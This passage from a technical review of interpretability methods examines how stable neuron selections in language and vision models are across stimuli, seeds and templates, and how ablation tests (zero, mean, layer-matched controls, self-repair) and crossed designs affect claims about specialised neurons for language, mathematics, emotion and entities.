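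Their figures are also less precise because the classifier selected only 10, 8 and 4 neurons for the three question sets. The Jaccard index for two identical sets of four neurons is 1, but it falls to 0.6 if they share only three neurons and to 0.33 if they share only two.

### When the new stimuli come from somewhere else

Kryvosheieva and colleagues took their sentences from an automatically generated benchmark, so both halves contained sentences of the same construction. The selections overlapped less between constructions. The benchmark has several tests of subject-verb agreement, and any two of them shared 40 per cent of their selected units on average. For determiner-noun agreement ("this book", "these books"), the average was 69 per cent. Both figures are far above chance, but a researcher who used only one subject-verb test would have missed, on average, more than half the units selected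 by another.

The researchers then compared the benchmark with three other collections of sentence pairs, and the overlaps were again above chance. One collection agreed better with the benchmark than its own two halves agreed with each other, but it had only 40 pairs, or 20 per half.

A noisy ranking can agree better with a precise ranking than with another noisy one. Suppose a large corpus and a small one measure the same underlying scores. If repeated rankings correlate at 0.9 for the large corpus and 0.4 for the small one, rankings from the two corpora should correlate at $\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.4} = 0.6$. A correlation of 0.6 between the corpora would therefore not indicate that their underlying scores differ.

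Other selections vary much more with the source of the stimuli. *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) looks for neurons in BERT that distinguish AI-written text from human writing. The neurons it classed as stable for one text generator were mostly different from those for another. The Jaccard index averaged 0.073, an overlap of about 14 per cent, compared with about 0.003 expected by chance, and ranged from 0 to 0.24. The overlap was near zero whenever only one of the two generators had been instruction-tuned. These neurons seem to respond mainly to features of text from a particular kind of generator, so "AI-text neurons" would be too general a name.

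*NeST* (2026) reports the opposite pattern for neurons related to safety. Selections from two sets of harmful prompts had an average Jaccard index of 0.90. Retraining the classifier with a different random seed gave an index of only 0.77, mostly because the selection changed near the threshold. The agreement between prompt sets is encouraging, but it might well be lower if the seed changed too. Methods that train a classifier therefore need testing with new seeds as well as new stimuli.

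### Correlated neurons and interchangeable choices

A selection can also be unstable because several neurons carry the same signal. Of the 22 neurons that Cavus and colleagues selected across the three question sets, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 with at least one neuron that the classifier had left out. The classifier could probably have used a substitute for each of those 19.

The type of penalty determines what a classifier does with such neurons. An L1 penalty, the one Cavus and colleagues used, adds up the absolute values of the weights. An L2 penalty adds up their squares. Suppose ten neurons have identical activations and the classifier needs a total weight of 1 on their shared signal:

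| How the classifier divides the weight | L1 penalty | L2 penalty |
|---|---|---|
| All on one neuron | 1 | 1 |
| Equally over ten neurons | 1 | 0.1 |

If ten neurons responded identically, the L1 penalty would be the same whether the classifier split a given weight among them or put it all on one. In real data the neurons would differ slightly, and a small chance advantage could give one of them most or all of the weight. With different stimuli, another neuron might have the advantage. The list of selected neurons would then change, even though the classifier would make nearly the same predictions.

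The L2 penalty spreads the weight across the group, so each of the ten neurons gets 0.1. A neuron outside the group with a weaker signal and a weight of 0.2 would rank above all of them. Ranking by L2 weights is more consistent for the group, but neurons that carry an important signal can rank low because many others carry it too.

Cavus and colleagues trained a second classifier with an L2 penalty and took as many of its top-ranked neurons as the L1 classifier had selected. The two selections shared 10 per cent of their neurons for trivia questions, 25 per cent for biomedical questions and none for web questions. The hallucination signal was still fairly stable, since a classifier trained on any one question set did better than chance on both of the others, even though the biomedical and web selections had no neurons in common.

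Scoring neurons one at a time avoids this competition for weight. If ten neurons have nearly identical activations, their t values are nearly identical too, so a ranking by t will usually select or reject them together. The overlap between halves can then vary widely from one split to the next, because the whole group crosses the cutoff at once. Such groups are likely among residual-stream coordinates, which often barely change from layer to layer.

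A researcher can test whether a signal stays stable even when the selected neurons change. She can group neurons whose activations correlate strongly and count how often each group contributes at least one neuron to the selection. She can also compare the predictions of classifiers trained on different selections. Low overlap between selections doesn't by itself show that the model works differently on the new stimuli. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) makes a similar point about circuits, the networks of connected components behind a particular behaviour. Different inputs can lead researchers to circuits that have different structures but carry out the same computation.

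### Why the winner's score shrinks

Selecting the highest scores also exaggerates them. A neuron's measured score is its true score plus some error, and neurons with a large positive error are more likely to reach the top. On new stimuli the error is as likely to be negative as positive, so the average score of the selected neurons falls. In the example with a correlation of 0.9, the top 1 per cent average 2.67 standard deviations above the mean in the half used to select them and 2.40 in the other half.

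A selected neuron's score falls more on new stimuli when it was chosen from many neurons using few stimuli. With 10 stimuli per category, the highest-scoring of GPT2-XL's 76,800 units would typically reach a d of about 2.5 even if no unit were selective, assuming the units varied independently. Its expected d on new stimuli would be zero.

*When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* reports that, in a representative model, the MLP neurons most selective for single concepts, such as Paris or Einstein, had a d-prime of about 6 on the sentences used to find them but about 2 on other sentences. For several concepts, the new score was lower than the study's control scores for made-up concepts. A d-prime of 2 is still a large separation, so many of the neurons were probably selective, but the original scores made the effect look about three times as large.

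Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009), in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, call using the same data for selection and later analysis "double dipping". To show how far this can mislead, they used brain scans of people who judged pictures in two tasks. They used all the scans to select voxels that responded differently between conditions, then trained a classifier on half the scans and tested it on the other half. The classifier identified both the task and the type of picture with over 90 per cent accuracy.

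The classifier did equally well when the researchers replaced the scans with random numbers. Its training and test data were separate, but the researchers had already used both to select the voxels. When they selected voxels without the test data, accuracy on random numbers fell to chance. On the real scans, accuracy for the task also fell to chance, so double dipping had produced that effect. Accuracy for the type of picture fell to about 75 per cent, so double dipping had exaggerated that effect, though it was still significant.

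The bias can also affect comparisons that the selection didn't directly use. Kriegeskorte and colleagues simulated a brain region that responded equally to conditions A and B and not at all to D. They selected voxels that responded more to A than to D, then compared A with B in the same data. The difference was significant at the 5 per cent level in 20 of 100 runs, four times as often as it should have been. Similarly, a researcher who selects neurons that respond more to addition than to entities will tend to find that these neurons also respond more to addition than to subtraction in the same prompts.

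Kriegeskorte and colleagues examined 134 brain-imaging papers from five leading journals in 2008 and found that 42 per cent contained at least one analysis of this kind. They didn't conclude that all of these papers were wrong, since some distortions may have been small or irrelevant to the main claim.

Selecting neurons on one part of the stimuli and scoring them on another corrects the scores but doesn't make the selection more stable. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* applies this rule to every choice that depends on the data, including which layer to use. To use all the stimuli for both steps, a researcher can swap the two parts and average the two held-out scores. She can then publish a list of neurons selected using all the stimuli, with the held-out average as an estimate of how selective such neurons are.

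### Prompts from one template

The methods above assume that the stimuli are independent, which is rarely true of prompts made from templates. Suppose a researcher makes 100 prompts by putting 20 pairs of numbers into each of five templates, such as "What is 12 plus 7?" and "12 + 7 =". If the wording accounts for half the variance in a neuron's activation, the average over these prompts is about as precise as an average over 10 independent prompts.

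Lazic (2010), in *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, describes the mistake of treating related observations as independent. He found it in 12 per cent of the papers in one issue of a leading neuroscience journal and suspected it in another 36 per cent. In a ranking by t, this mistake makes the standard errors too small and the scores too large.

Drawing the 100 prompts one by one in a bootstrap also makes the selection look too stable. Practically every sample will include all five templates, so the bootstrap shows how the selection would vary with different numbers but not with different wordings. To test both, the researcher should draw whole templates, keeping or dropping all 20 prompts of each together. A split-half test should likewise put each template entirely in one half. Grammatical sentences and their ungrammatical partners should stay together for the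 same reason.

The wording of the prompts can matter a great deal. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) distinguish variation caused by drawing new prompts of the same kind from variation caused by rephrasing them. Their improved method for finding circuits substantially reduced the variation between batches. However, prompts with different templates tended to activate different circuits in the model, so adding more prompts from the same template would not remove the variation caused by rephrasing.

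With only five templates, even a bootstrap of whole templates is crude, because it can draw only 126 different samples. Adding templates would help more than adding numbers to the existing ones. A simpler check is to leave out one template at a time, select neurons using the other four, and test whether those neurons still distinguish the categories on the one left out.

### What to report

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) notes that circuit studies rarely report how uncertain or stable their results are. Reporting a single overlap figure helps, but it doesn't show which selected neurons are reliable.

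Selection frequency is how often each neuron qualifies when the selection is repeated on many resamples of the data. Ein-Dor, Kela and colleagues measured it for genes, using 10,000 random groups of patients. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, applied the same idea to choosing the best label for a given neuron. They drew 100 bootstrap samples of images, counted how often each label won, and reported the smallest group of labels that together won at least 95 times. A neuron's explanation is much more reliable if this group contains one label rather than ten.

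Bootstrap frequencies need a suitable baseline. If no neuron is selective, a neuron that reaches the top 1 per cent by chance will still rank there in about 28 per cent of bootstrap samples, because those samples reuse the data that put it there.

Stability selection, a method from statistics, turns the frequencies into a cutoff. It repeats the selection on many random halves of the data and keeps only the neurons that qualify in a large share of them, such as 90 per cent. If each selection takes $q$ of $p$ neurons and the required share is $\pi$, the expected number of false positives is at most

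$$\frac{q^2}{(2\pi - 1)\,p}$$

For the top 768 of GPT2-XL's 76,800 units and a share of 90 per cent, the limit is 9.6 units. The formula assumes that the unselective units are interchangeable and that the selection does better than chance. The method also tends to reject neurons that are near-copies of one another. If an L1 classifier picks one of ten such neurons each time, each may qualify in only 10 per cent of the halves, and the method would drop them all.

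A rank interval shows how much a neuron's rank varies when the stimuli are resampled. For example, a neuron ranked 12th might fall between 3rd and 240th in 95 per cent of resamples, while one ranked 15th stays between 9th and 30th. The neuron ranked 15th is the safer choice for further study. Bootstrap intervals make the leading neurons look somewhat worse than they are, since resampling adds noise and the top-ranked neuron can only move down.

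It also helps to show how the overlap grows with the number of stimuli. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RACE*, ranked the MLP neurons in each layer of Qwen3-4B by how strongly and consistently they contributed to the layer's output on programming problems. They compared selections from some of the problems with the selection from all 378:

| Number of problems | Jaccard index, top 1% | Jaccard index, top 10% |
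|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| 50 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| 100 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| 200 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| 300 | 0.92 | 0.94 |

The top 1 per cent was less stable than the top 10 per cent at every size, as the calculation for normal scores would suggest. Agreement in the table rises with the number of problems partly because each smaller set was contained in the full set. With 300 of the 378 problems in common, about half of the top 1 per cent would recur even if the scores were pure noise. The figures for 10 and 50 problems are more informative because those sets are only a small part of the full set.

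Comparing separate sets of equal size avoids the problem. With 1,000 stimuli, a researcher could compare 50 with 50, then 100 with 100, and so on up to 500 with 500. She can also estimate the effect of adding stimuli. If scores from two sets correlate at $r$, doubling both sets should raise the correlation to $2r/(1+r)$, so 0.8 would become 0.89. If the scores are normally distributed, the overlap between the top 1 per cent of neurons in each set would then rise from 38 to about 52 per cent.

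## Do the top-ranked neurons matter when they are switched off?

Top-ranked neurons often matter, but a high score doesn't guarantee it. Switching off the units that respond most to sentences leaves a language model barely able to write. The same method picked out units for mathematics and for understanding other minds, and in one large study switching those off did no more damage than switching off random units. The scoring method explains part of this difference. The design of the ablation test matters too, because a poorly controlled test can exaggerate or hide a neuron's role.

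### Controls for an ablation test

Removing almost any large set of neurons harms a model, so a loss of performance is weak evidence on its own that the top-ranked neurons are specialised. Researchers also need to compare the loss with that from removing several random sets of the same size, and to use new stimuli.

The random sets should contain the same number of neurons from each layer as the selected set. A change in an early layer alters the input to every later layer, while a change near the output affects few other layers. If the selected neurons are mostly in early layers, switching them off could therefore do more damage than switching off random neurons from the whole network, even if the score is bad at identifying specialised neurons.

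Testing the model on an unrelated task as well helps to separate neurons that serve one ability from neurons that the model needs for everything. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) applies this control to attention heads, the separate components of an attention layer. Switching off five heads chosen for school mathematics problems lowered Llama-3.1-8B's performance on those problems by 41 per cent, but its performance on general tasks by only 1 per cent. Switching off five random heads lowered the mathematics score by about 6 per cent.

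Researchers should also measure accuracy on each class separately. Leavitt and Morcos describe a vision study by Bolei Zhou and colleagues (2018) in which removing class-selective units made a network worse at some classes and better at others. Overall accuracy often stayed the same, so an average alone would have hidden these changes.

### Zero, the mean or another value

Researchers must also choose a value to put in place of each neuron's activation. The next table shows how much zero and mean ablation would change the activations of the five example neurons, on average, if the mean covers all eight prompts:

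| Neuron | Zero, operations | Zero, entities | Mean, operations | Mean, entities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −12 | −8 | −2 | +2 |
| B | −2 | −1 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| C | −0.2 | 0 | −0.1 | +0.1 |
| D | −2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| E | −5 | −5 | 0 | 0 |

Zeroing E removes an average of 5 from both categories, although E carries no information about the category. Later layers may depend on that steady contribution, so zeroing E could damage the model for reasons unrelated to arithmetic. Mean ablation keeps the steady part and removes only the variation. It also removes D's information about the category, which the averages in the table hide. D gave 0 or 4 for operations and 2 for every entity, and after mean ablation it gives 2 for both.

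Setting a neuron to 0 or to its mean can put the model in an unnatural state. B's activations lie between 0.8 and 1.2 for entities and between 1.8 and 2.2 for operations, so B never produces 0 or its mean of 1.5. Fixing B at either value gives later layers an input unlike any in training, and they may fail even if they don't use B's information.

*Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) describes zero ablation as more aggressive than mean ablation. All components of a transformer share the residual stream, so zeroing an irrelevant one can disturb later components that matter. When the researchers reduced a model to the components needed for one task, they had to keep more components with zero ablation.

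*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value, and lists several alternatives. One is the neuron's activation on a matched prompt, which is at least a value the neuron really takes. Another is whichever constant does the least harm to the model's predictions, so that any remaining damage is more likely to come from lost information. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) treats zero and the mean as two doses of the same intervention, and checks whether each dose stays within the model's normal range.

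Some results hold under both zero and mean ablation. Kryvosheieva and colleagues found that removing their top syntax units did more damage than removing random units with either method. For the mathematics heads, mean ablation lowered performance by 36 per cent, close to the 41 per cent for zero ablation.

### Redundancy and self-repair

An ablation can also do too little damage to show that a neuron matters. If two neurons carry the same signal, the network may need only one of them, so a researcher who switches them off one at a time could wrongly conclude that neither matters. Switching off a group of neurons together reduces this problem, but only if the group includes every neuron that carries the signal.

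Language models can also compensate for a missing part even when it has no exact copy. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers removed one attention layer while a model was recalling a fact, a later attention layer contributed more to the answer, and some MLP layers that normally lower the answer's logit lowered it less. In the middle layers, where the effect was strongest, these changes restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit, so a component that contributes 10 to the logit would seem to contribute only 3.

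*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) traces part of this compensation to individual neurons in the last MLP layer. These neurons usually suppress the predicted word, but they suppress it less when an attention head that supports the word is removed. About 60 per cent of the layer's neurons hardly changed, and the rest changed by varying amounts. Normalisation also contributes. Each layer rescales the residual stream to a standard size, so removing one component can increase the effect of the others.

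These experiments removed attention layers and heads, and models may compensate less for a few missing MLP neurons. But the results show why a small effect from switching off a neuron is poor evidence that the neuron is unimportant in the intact model.

### The language units

AlKhamissi and colleagues found a large average drop in performance when they switched off the units that responded more to sentences than to strings of non-words. They tested ten models on three language benchmarks, and compared the selected units with three random sets of the same size. Switching off 0.125 per cent of the units produced a drop with a Cohen's d of 0.8, compared with 0.1 for the random sets.

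The damage is easier to see in the model's writing. Mistral-7B normally continues "The quick brown fox" with "jumps over the lazy dog". It still did so when a random 1 per cent of its units were switched off, but when its top 1 per cent of language units were switched off, it wrote "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool".

The random sets were a demanding control in one respect, because their units were scattered over the residual stream. In a model with 32 layers, a random 1 per cent of units would include about 28 per cent of the coordinates in at least one layer. The models still performed well with these units switched off. However, the researchers didn't match the random sets to the language units by layer, so the position of the language units may explain some of the difference.

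There was also no unrelated task that the models could still do. AlKhamissi and colleagues argue that none exists, because a model that can't understand sentences can't attempt any task given in words. Their result is therefore strong evidence that the units are essential, but much weaker evidence that they are specialised for language, because units that every computation needs would have passed the same test. Switching the units off did harm the models' ability to judge whether a sentence is acceptable much more than their ability to decide whether a passage answers a question.

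The other two localisers gave mixed results. If the units selected by the hard-versus-easy arithmetic contrast support demanding thought, removing them should lower performance most on the hardest mathematics questions. AlKhamissi and colleagues saw this in three of ten models. Removing the units selected by the false-belief contrast had the expected effect in four of ten.

### Mathematics and theory of mind

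Jamaa and colleagues repeated these two tests on a larger scale, with 11 language models and 5 vision-language models of 3 to 90 billion parameters. They used three benchmarks for theory of mind (the ability to work out what other people believe) and three for mathematical reasoning. In each model they zeroed the top 1 per cent of units by t, the bottom 1 per cent, and 15 random sets.

Switching off the top units did not do significantly more damage than switching off the controls on any of the six benchmarks. On MATH, the text-only mathematics benchmark, switching off the bottom units did significantly more damage than switching off either the top units or random ones. On all three theory-of-mind benchmarks, switching off the units from the arithmetic localiser did more damage than switching off those from the theory-of-mind localiser.

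Too few stimuli could explain part of the failure, since the theory-of-mind localiser has only 10 stories per condition. But the clearest failure was in mathematics, and the arithmetic localiser has 100 problems per condition. Adding more stories of the same kind might help with theory of mind, but it wouldn't solve the whole problem.

The bottom units were also a poor control. They have the most negative t values, so they respond more to easy arithmetic than to hard arithmetic, but Jamaa and colleagues describe them as the units with the lowest activation and the least involvement in the task. To solve mathematics problems, a model may well need units that respond to easy arithmetic. Units with t values near zero would have been a better control.

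The sign of t means even less for units in the residual stream. In these models, reversing the sign of a coordinate in every weight that reads or writes it would leave the model's output unchanged, but it would also reverse the sign of the coordinate's t and turn a top unit into a bottom unit. There is therefore little reason to expect one end of the ranking to matter more than the other.

The arithmetic contrast may also have missed many of the units the researchers wanted to find. A unit that supports addition for both small and large numbers responds equally in both conditions, so its t is near zero. The units that the contrast did select may respond to the size or length of the numbers, which has little to do with the algebra and geometry in MATH. Jamaa and colleagues suggest adding multiplication, division, logic puzzles and memory tasks to the localiser.

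Their scoring method could have made the results even harder to interpret. The models had to answer by generating the letter of the correct option, so an ablation that disrupts their ability to do this lowers accuracy on every benchmark, even if it leaves reasoning intact.

A later study suggests that the localiser was at fault and that the models do have specialised neurons. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, used gradient-based attribution on MLP neurons. Their stimuli were pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers, such as "86 + 15" and "86 + 16". For each of 46 tasks, they selected the top 0.1 per cent of neurons and replaced their activations with those from the other problem in the pair. They then measured accuracy on the other 45 tasks, averaged over six models:

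| Neurons selected for | Loss of accuracy on other tasks in the same domain | Loss of accuracy in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

Over all pairs of tasks, the average loss was 25.9 per cent within a domain and 2.5 per cent across domains. The neurons for the different kinds of reasoning are in roughly the same middle and late layers, so each domain's neurons act as a rough layer-matched control for the others.

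Replacing an activation with its value on a matched problem can underestimate damage to other domains, because the activation of a neuron like E, which responds equally to both problems, doesn't change. But Han and colleagues got similar results with zero and mean ablation, so this underestimate can't explain the pattern.

Qwen2.5-32B, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.1-70B appear in both studies, so the choice of models probably doesn't explain the disagreement. The studies differ in the score, the kind of neuron, the stimuli and the benchmarks, and nobody can yet tell which difference matters most. Social reasoning had the smallest loss within its own domain, and may simply be harder to disrupt.

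Han and colleagues also worked around the missing control for language by switching off the neurons selected for grammar and word meaning. The models then made grammatical mistakes but could mostly still reason, so at least some language neurons are not essential for every task presented in words.

### Emotion neurons and the gap between categories

Zhao and colleagues built the comparison between categories into their main measure. They switched off the top neurons for each emotion and tested their three speech-processing models on new recordings from three datasets. If removing the "anger" neurons lowers accuracy by 14 points on angry speech and by 1 point on average for the other emotions, the gap is 13 points. The four scores they compared gave these average gaps, where a positive number means more damage to the intended emotion:

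| Score | Qwen2.5-Omni | Kimi-Audio | Audio Flamingo 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation from the average over all emotions | 13.3 | 12.4 | 13.2 |
| Margin between the top two emotions | 15.3 | 12.1 | 15.3 |
| Activation probability | 0.3 | −0.8 | −0.7 |
| Entropy (LAPE) | −1.0 | −0.1 | 4.6 |

All four scores start from the same activation probabilities, so whether the test found specialised neurons depended only on the formula. Switching off random neurons changed accuracy by about half a point at most. The random sets weren't matched by layer, but Zhao and colleagues report that matched sets gave similar results in a pilot test.

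A gap of this kind could arise because the neurons help the model recognise an emotion, or only because they make it more willing to give that answer. A model that rarely answers "anger" will do badly on angry speech, and slightly better on other speech that it used to mistake for anger. With the margin score, accuracy on the other emotions rose by 0.4 to 1.8 points, which fits this pattern. The researchers shuffled the numbering of the answer options, which rules out a preference for a particular number but not for a particular emotion. Counting how often the model wrongly answers "anger" before and after the ablation would help distinguish the two explanations.

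Amplifying the neurons selected by the two successful scores, rather than switching them off, raised accuracy on the intended emotion by about 2 to 3 points and slightly lowered accuracy on the others. General damage is therefore unlikely to explain the gaps, though amplification could also work by biasing the model towards an answer. Neurons selected on one dataset often affected the same emotion in another, though this was least reliable for neutral speech.

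### A stable ranking can still be wrong

Eswar and colleagues tested whether rankings that barely change with the stimuli also identify the parts a model needs. As in their test of combined rankings, they zeroed weight rows ranked by general importance. They measured the damage by perplexity, which for a text of $N$ tokens is

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})\right)$$

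Here $p$ is the probability the model assigns to each actual token $w_i$ given the tokens before it. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely tokens. The intact Llama-3.1-8B had a perplexity of 10.6.

The researchers removed rows in two orders. Starting with the least important rows should do little damage if the ranking is good, and starting with the most important should do a lot. They measured stability as the rank correlation between scores from 8 text samples and scores from 128. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B with 30 per cent of the rows removed:

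| Ranking | Stability | Perplexity, least important removed | Perplexity, most important removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean activation | 0.994 | 139,874 | 930,749 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.965 | 97.8 | 1,400,000 |
| Relevance propagation | 0.913 | 830 | 8,320,000 |
| Random | – | 762,286 | 645,432 |

Mean activation gave the most stable ranking of the three scores but was by far the worst for choosing which rows to remove. The typical size of a row's output probably depends mostly on its weights, which would explain why a few samples were enough to measure it accurately. But a row with small outputs can still be essential. Llama's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so giving them all equal probability would produce a perplexity of about 128,000. Removing the rows with the smallest activations raised perplexity above that.

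Switching off neurons at this level did considerable harm even when they were selected with integrated gradients. Perplexity rose to 97.8, nine times the intact model's value, and average accuracy on eight other benchmarks fell from 67 to 38 per cent.

The last column can't separate good rankings from bad ones, because removing 30 per cent of the rows in any of these orders destroys the model. At 5 per cent, removing the most active rows raised perplexity to 715,000, about as much as removing the top rows by integrated gradients. So large activations did mark rows that the model needed. The ranking failed at the bottom of the list, whereas the search for specialised neurons uses the top. The audit doesn't show that highly active neurons are unimportant, but their importance may have nothing to do with any one category.

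Whether mean activation failed depended on the cutoff and the model. In Gemma-3-12B, removing the 10 per cent of rows with the lowest mean activation left perplexity at its original 19.0, while choosing the rows by integrated gradients raised it to 57.1. At 20 per cent, choosing by mean activation made the model unusable, while choosing by integrated gradients raised perplexity only to 70.8.

Eswar and colleagues acknowledge that zeroing rows can put a model in an unnatural state. They argue that this affects both removal orders equally and so cancels when one perplexity is subtracted from the other. This is doubtful once the model has collapsed, because perplexity then no longer measures damage consistently. Measured by this difference, integrated gradients beat mean activation by less than a factor of two, although the two methods' perplexities after removing the least important rows differ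 1,400-fold.

Layer-matched random sets are a clearer test because they separate the choice of layers from the choice of rows within them. Removing random rows, but the same number from each layer as integrated gradients removed, gave a perplexity of 1,301. Removing unmatched random rows gave 762,286, so much of the method's advantage came from choosing the right layers. Choosing the right rows within those layers lowered perplexity further, to 97.8. For relevance propagation, layer-matched random rows gave 459, which was better than the 830 from the method's own choice of rows. A comparison with only unmatched random rows would have made that choice look excellent.

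### Selectivity and usefulness in vision networks

Research on image classifiers had already shown that selective units aren't always useful. Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022), in *Much Easier Said Than Done*, sorted the units in each layer of four networks into 16 equal groups by how selective they were for a class and how active they were overall. They zeroed one group at a time and measured how far the correct class fell in the network's ranking of possible answers.

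Removing the units that were both highly selective and highly active usually did the most damage. Selectivity alone predicted the damage poorly. Units that responded much less to the target class than to other classes were also good at identifying it, but removing them barely affected the network's ability to recognise it.

Zero ablation may have produced part of this pattern. Setting a unit to zero changes it more if it is highly active, and hardly changes it if it is nearly silent for the target class. Mean ablation would show whether those nearly silent units matter, because it would make them active when they should be silent.

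Leavitt and Morcos avoided ablation altogether by changing how much selectivity a network learned. They added the average class selectivity index of its units to the quantity that training minimises:

$$\text{loss} = \text{classification error} - \alpha \cdot \text{average selectivity}$$

A negative $\alpha$ penalises selectivity and a positive one rewards it. The penalty avoids the problem of redundancy because it applies to all units at once and the network can adapt during training.

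Without a penalty on selectivity, a ResNet18 network trained on small photographs had an average selectivity of 0.35 and an accuracy of 51.6 per cent. Adding the penalty lowered average selectivity to 0.22 and raised accuracy to 53.6 per cent. When selectivity was reduced to 0.12, accuracy was about the same as without the penalty, and it fell below that level only when selectivity was reduced further. In a ResNet20 network trained on a simpler set of images, reducing selectivity about 20-fold lowered accuracy by only 2 percentage points.

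Rewarding selectivity during training lowered accuracy even at the smallest reward tested, and a strong reward reduced ResNet18's accuracy to about 25 per cent. Networks trained without the reward seemed to have about as much selectivity as they could without losing accuracy.

The penalty could in principle move selectivity from single units to combinations of units instead of reducing it overall. Leavitt and Morcos therefore searched for the most selective combinations, and found that the penalty had reduced selectivity there too.

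Their experiment shows that an image classifier can learn to work well with units that are much less selective. An ordinary network may still use its selective units, because a network trained under the penalty may solve the problem differently. To find out what an existing network relies on, researchers have to intervene on that network's own neurons.

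## Which scores have been used to find neurons for entities and operations?

Researchers have looked for entity neurons by scoring how consistently a neuron responds to a name, and for relation neurons by average precision. To find neurons for addition, they have used gradient-based attribution and a score based on where a neuron's output goes. None of these studies simply compared operation prompts with entity prompts, and such a comparison would be hard to interpret.

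### Why one contrast isn't enough

"12 + 7 =" uses digits and symbols, while "Marie Curie was born in" uses words. The two prompts also differ in word frequency ("Curie" is much rarer than "+") and in length, which puts their last tokens at different positions. Comparing a neuron's responses to the two prompts therefore can't show whether it responds to the operation or to one of these other differences.

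Repeating the analysis on new prompts won't expose the problem, because they contain the same differences. A neuron that responds to digits will therefore pass a split-half test. It may even pass an ablation test, because a model that can't process digits will fail at arithmetic but can still complete sentences about Marie Curie.

A crossed design removes many of these differences by pairing every operation with every operand. Suppose a neuron has these average activations:

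| | 7 | 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add | 9 | 5 | 7 |
| Subtract | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Mean | 7 | 3 | |

The operation effect is the difference between the row means, 7 − 3 = 4. The operand effect, the difference between the column means, is also 4. A contrast between addition and subtraction would select this neuron, although the operand affects it just as much as the operation does. A researcher who tested only "add 7" and "subtract 3" would find a difference of 8 and couldn't separate the two effects.

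She also needs the interaction, which is half the difference between the operation effect at 7 and the operation effect at 3. Here both are 4, so the interaction is 0. If $A$ is the operation effect, $B$ the operand effect and $I$ the interaction, she can score specificity as

$$\frac{A^2}{A^2 + B^2 + I^2}$$

The denominator is the total variation among the four averages, so the score is the share of that variation due to the operation alone. These three neurons all have an operation effect of 4:

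| Add 7, add 3, subtract 7, subtract 3 | Operand effect | Interaction | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7, 7, 3, 3 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 9, 5, 5, 1 | 4 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 9, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 4 | 0.33 |

Only the first is specific to the operation. The third responds to a single combination.

Like the class selectivity index, this score doesn't measure size, so the researcher should also require a minimum operation effect. With many operands, she must allow for noise, which adds more to the operand effect than to the operation effect because more operand averages can vary.

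Crossing operations with operands leaves one confound, because addition gives larger results than subtraction. Suppose every calculation starts from 12 and a neuron's activation equals the result. Its average activations for 12 + 7, 12 + 3, 12 − 7 and 12 − 3 are 19, 15, 5 and 9. These give a specificity of 0.86, even though the neuron responds only to the result. Including pairs with equal results, such as "12 + 7" and "26 − 7", would reveal the confound.

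### Crossed designs in practice

Kutter, Boström and colleagues (2022), in *Neuronal codes for arithmetic rule processing in the human brain*, used a crossed design to study 585 neurons in nine people. Participants saw a number, an instruction to add or subtract, and then a second number. The instruction was either a sign or a German word, and the numbers appeared as dots or numerals. The researchers measured each neuron's response to the instruction before the second number appeared, so the result of the calculation couldn't yet affect the response.

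At a significance level of 0.01, 28 neurons responded differently to addition and subtraction, compared with about 6 expected by chance. Eight of them also showed a significant effect of another factor, such as whether the instruction was a sign or a word. Kutter and colleagues called the remaining 20 exclusively rule-selective.

A rule that requires an effect to be non-significant becomes stricter as the data grow, because a small effect can become significant with more data. *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks* (Zhang and Wu, 2020) re-examined a report of number-selective units in a network trained only to recognise objects. The original researchers had shown the network 1 to 30 dots in three visual styles. A unit qualified if the number of dots had a significant effect but the style and the interaction did not. With 7 images for each combination of number and style, 9.6 per cent of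 units qualified. The share fell to about 2 per cent with 20 images and to zero with 80. In an untrained network, 12.8 per cent qualified with 7 images.

Zhang and Wu conclude that the original finding came from too small a sample. But chance alone should make the number of dots significant in only about 1 per cent of units, however many images there are. A more likely reason for the decline is that, with more images, even a slight effect of style becomes significant and disqualifies the unit. Units can still satisfy the rule, since about 60 per cent of those in a network trained to count dots qualified with 100 images per combination. Comparing the sizes of the effects, as the specificity score does, makes the result depend less on the number of stimuli.

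### One neuron per entity

For entities, the equivalent of a crossed design is to ask about the same attributes of every entity. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* looks for one MLP neuron for each of 200 well-known people, places and other subjects, using prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump". Varying the attribute helps to distinguish a neuron for Trump from a neuron for one fact about him.

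They recorded each neuron's activation at the last token of the name. They then converted it to $z$, its distance in standard deviations from the neuron's average on 399 general prompts. If $\bar{z}$ is the average over an entity's prompts and $s_z$ is the standard deviation, the score is

$$S = \frac{\bar{z}^2}{s_z}$$

with a tiny constant in the denominator to avoid division by zero. This rewards both strong and regular responses. Squaring removes the sign, so a neuron that the name strongly suppresses can also rank first. For each entity, the researchers kept only the highest-scoring neuron in the whole model.

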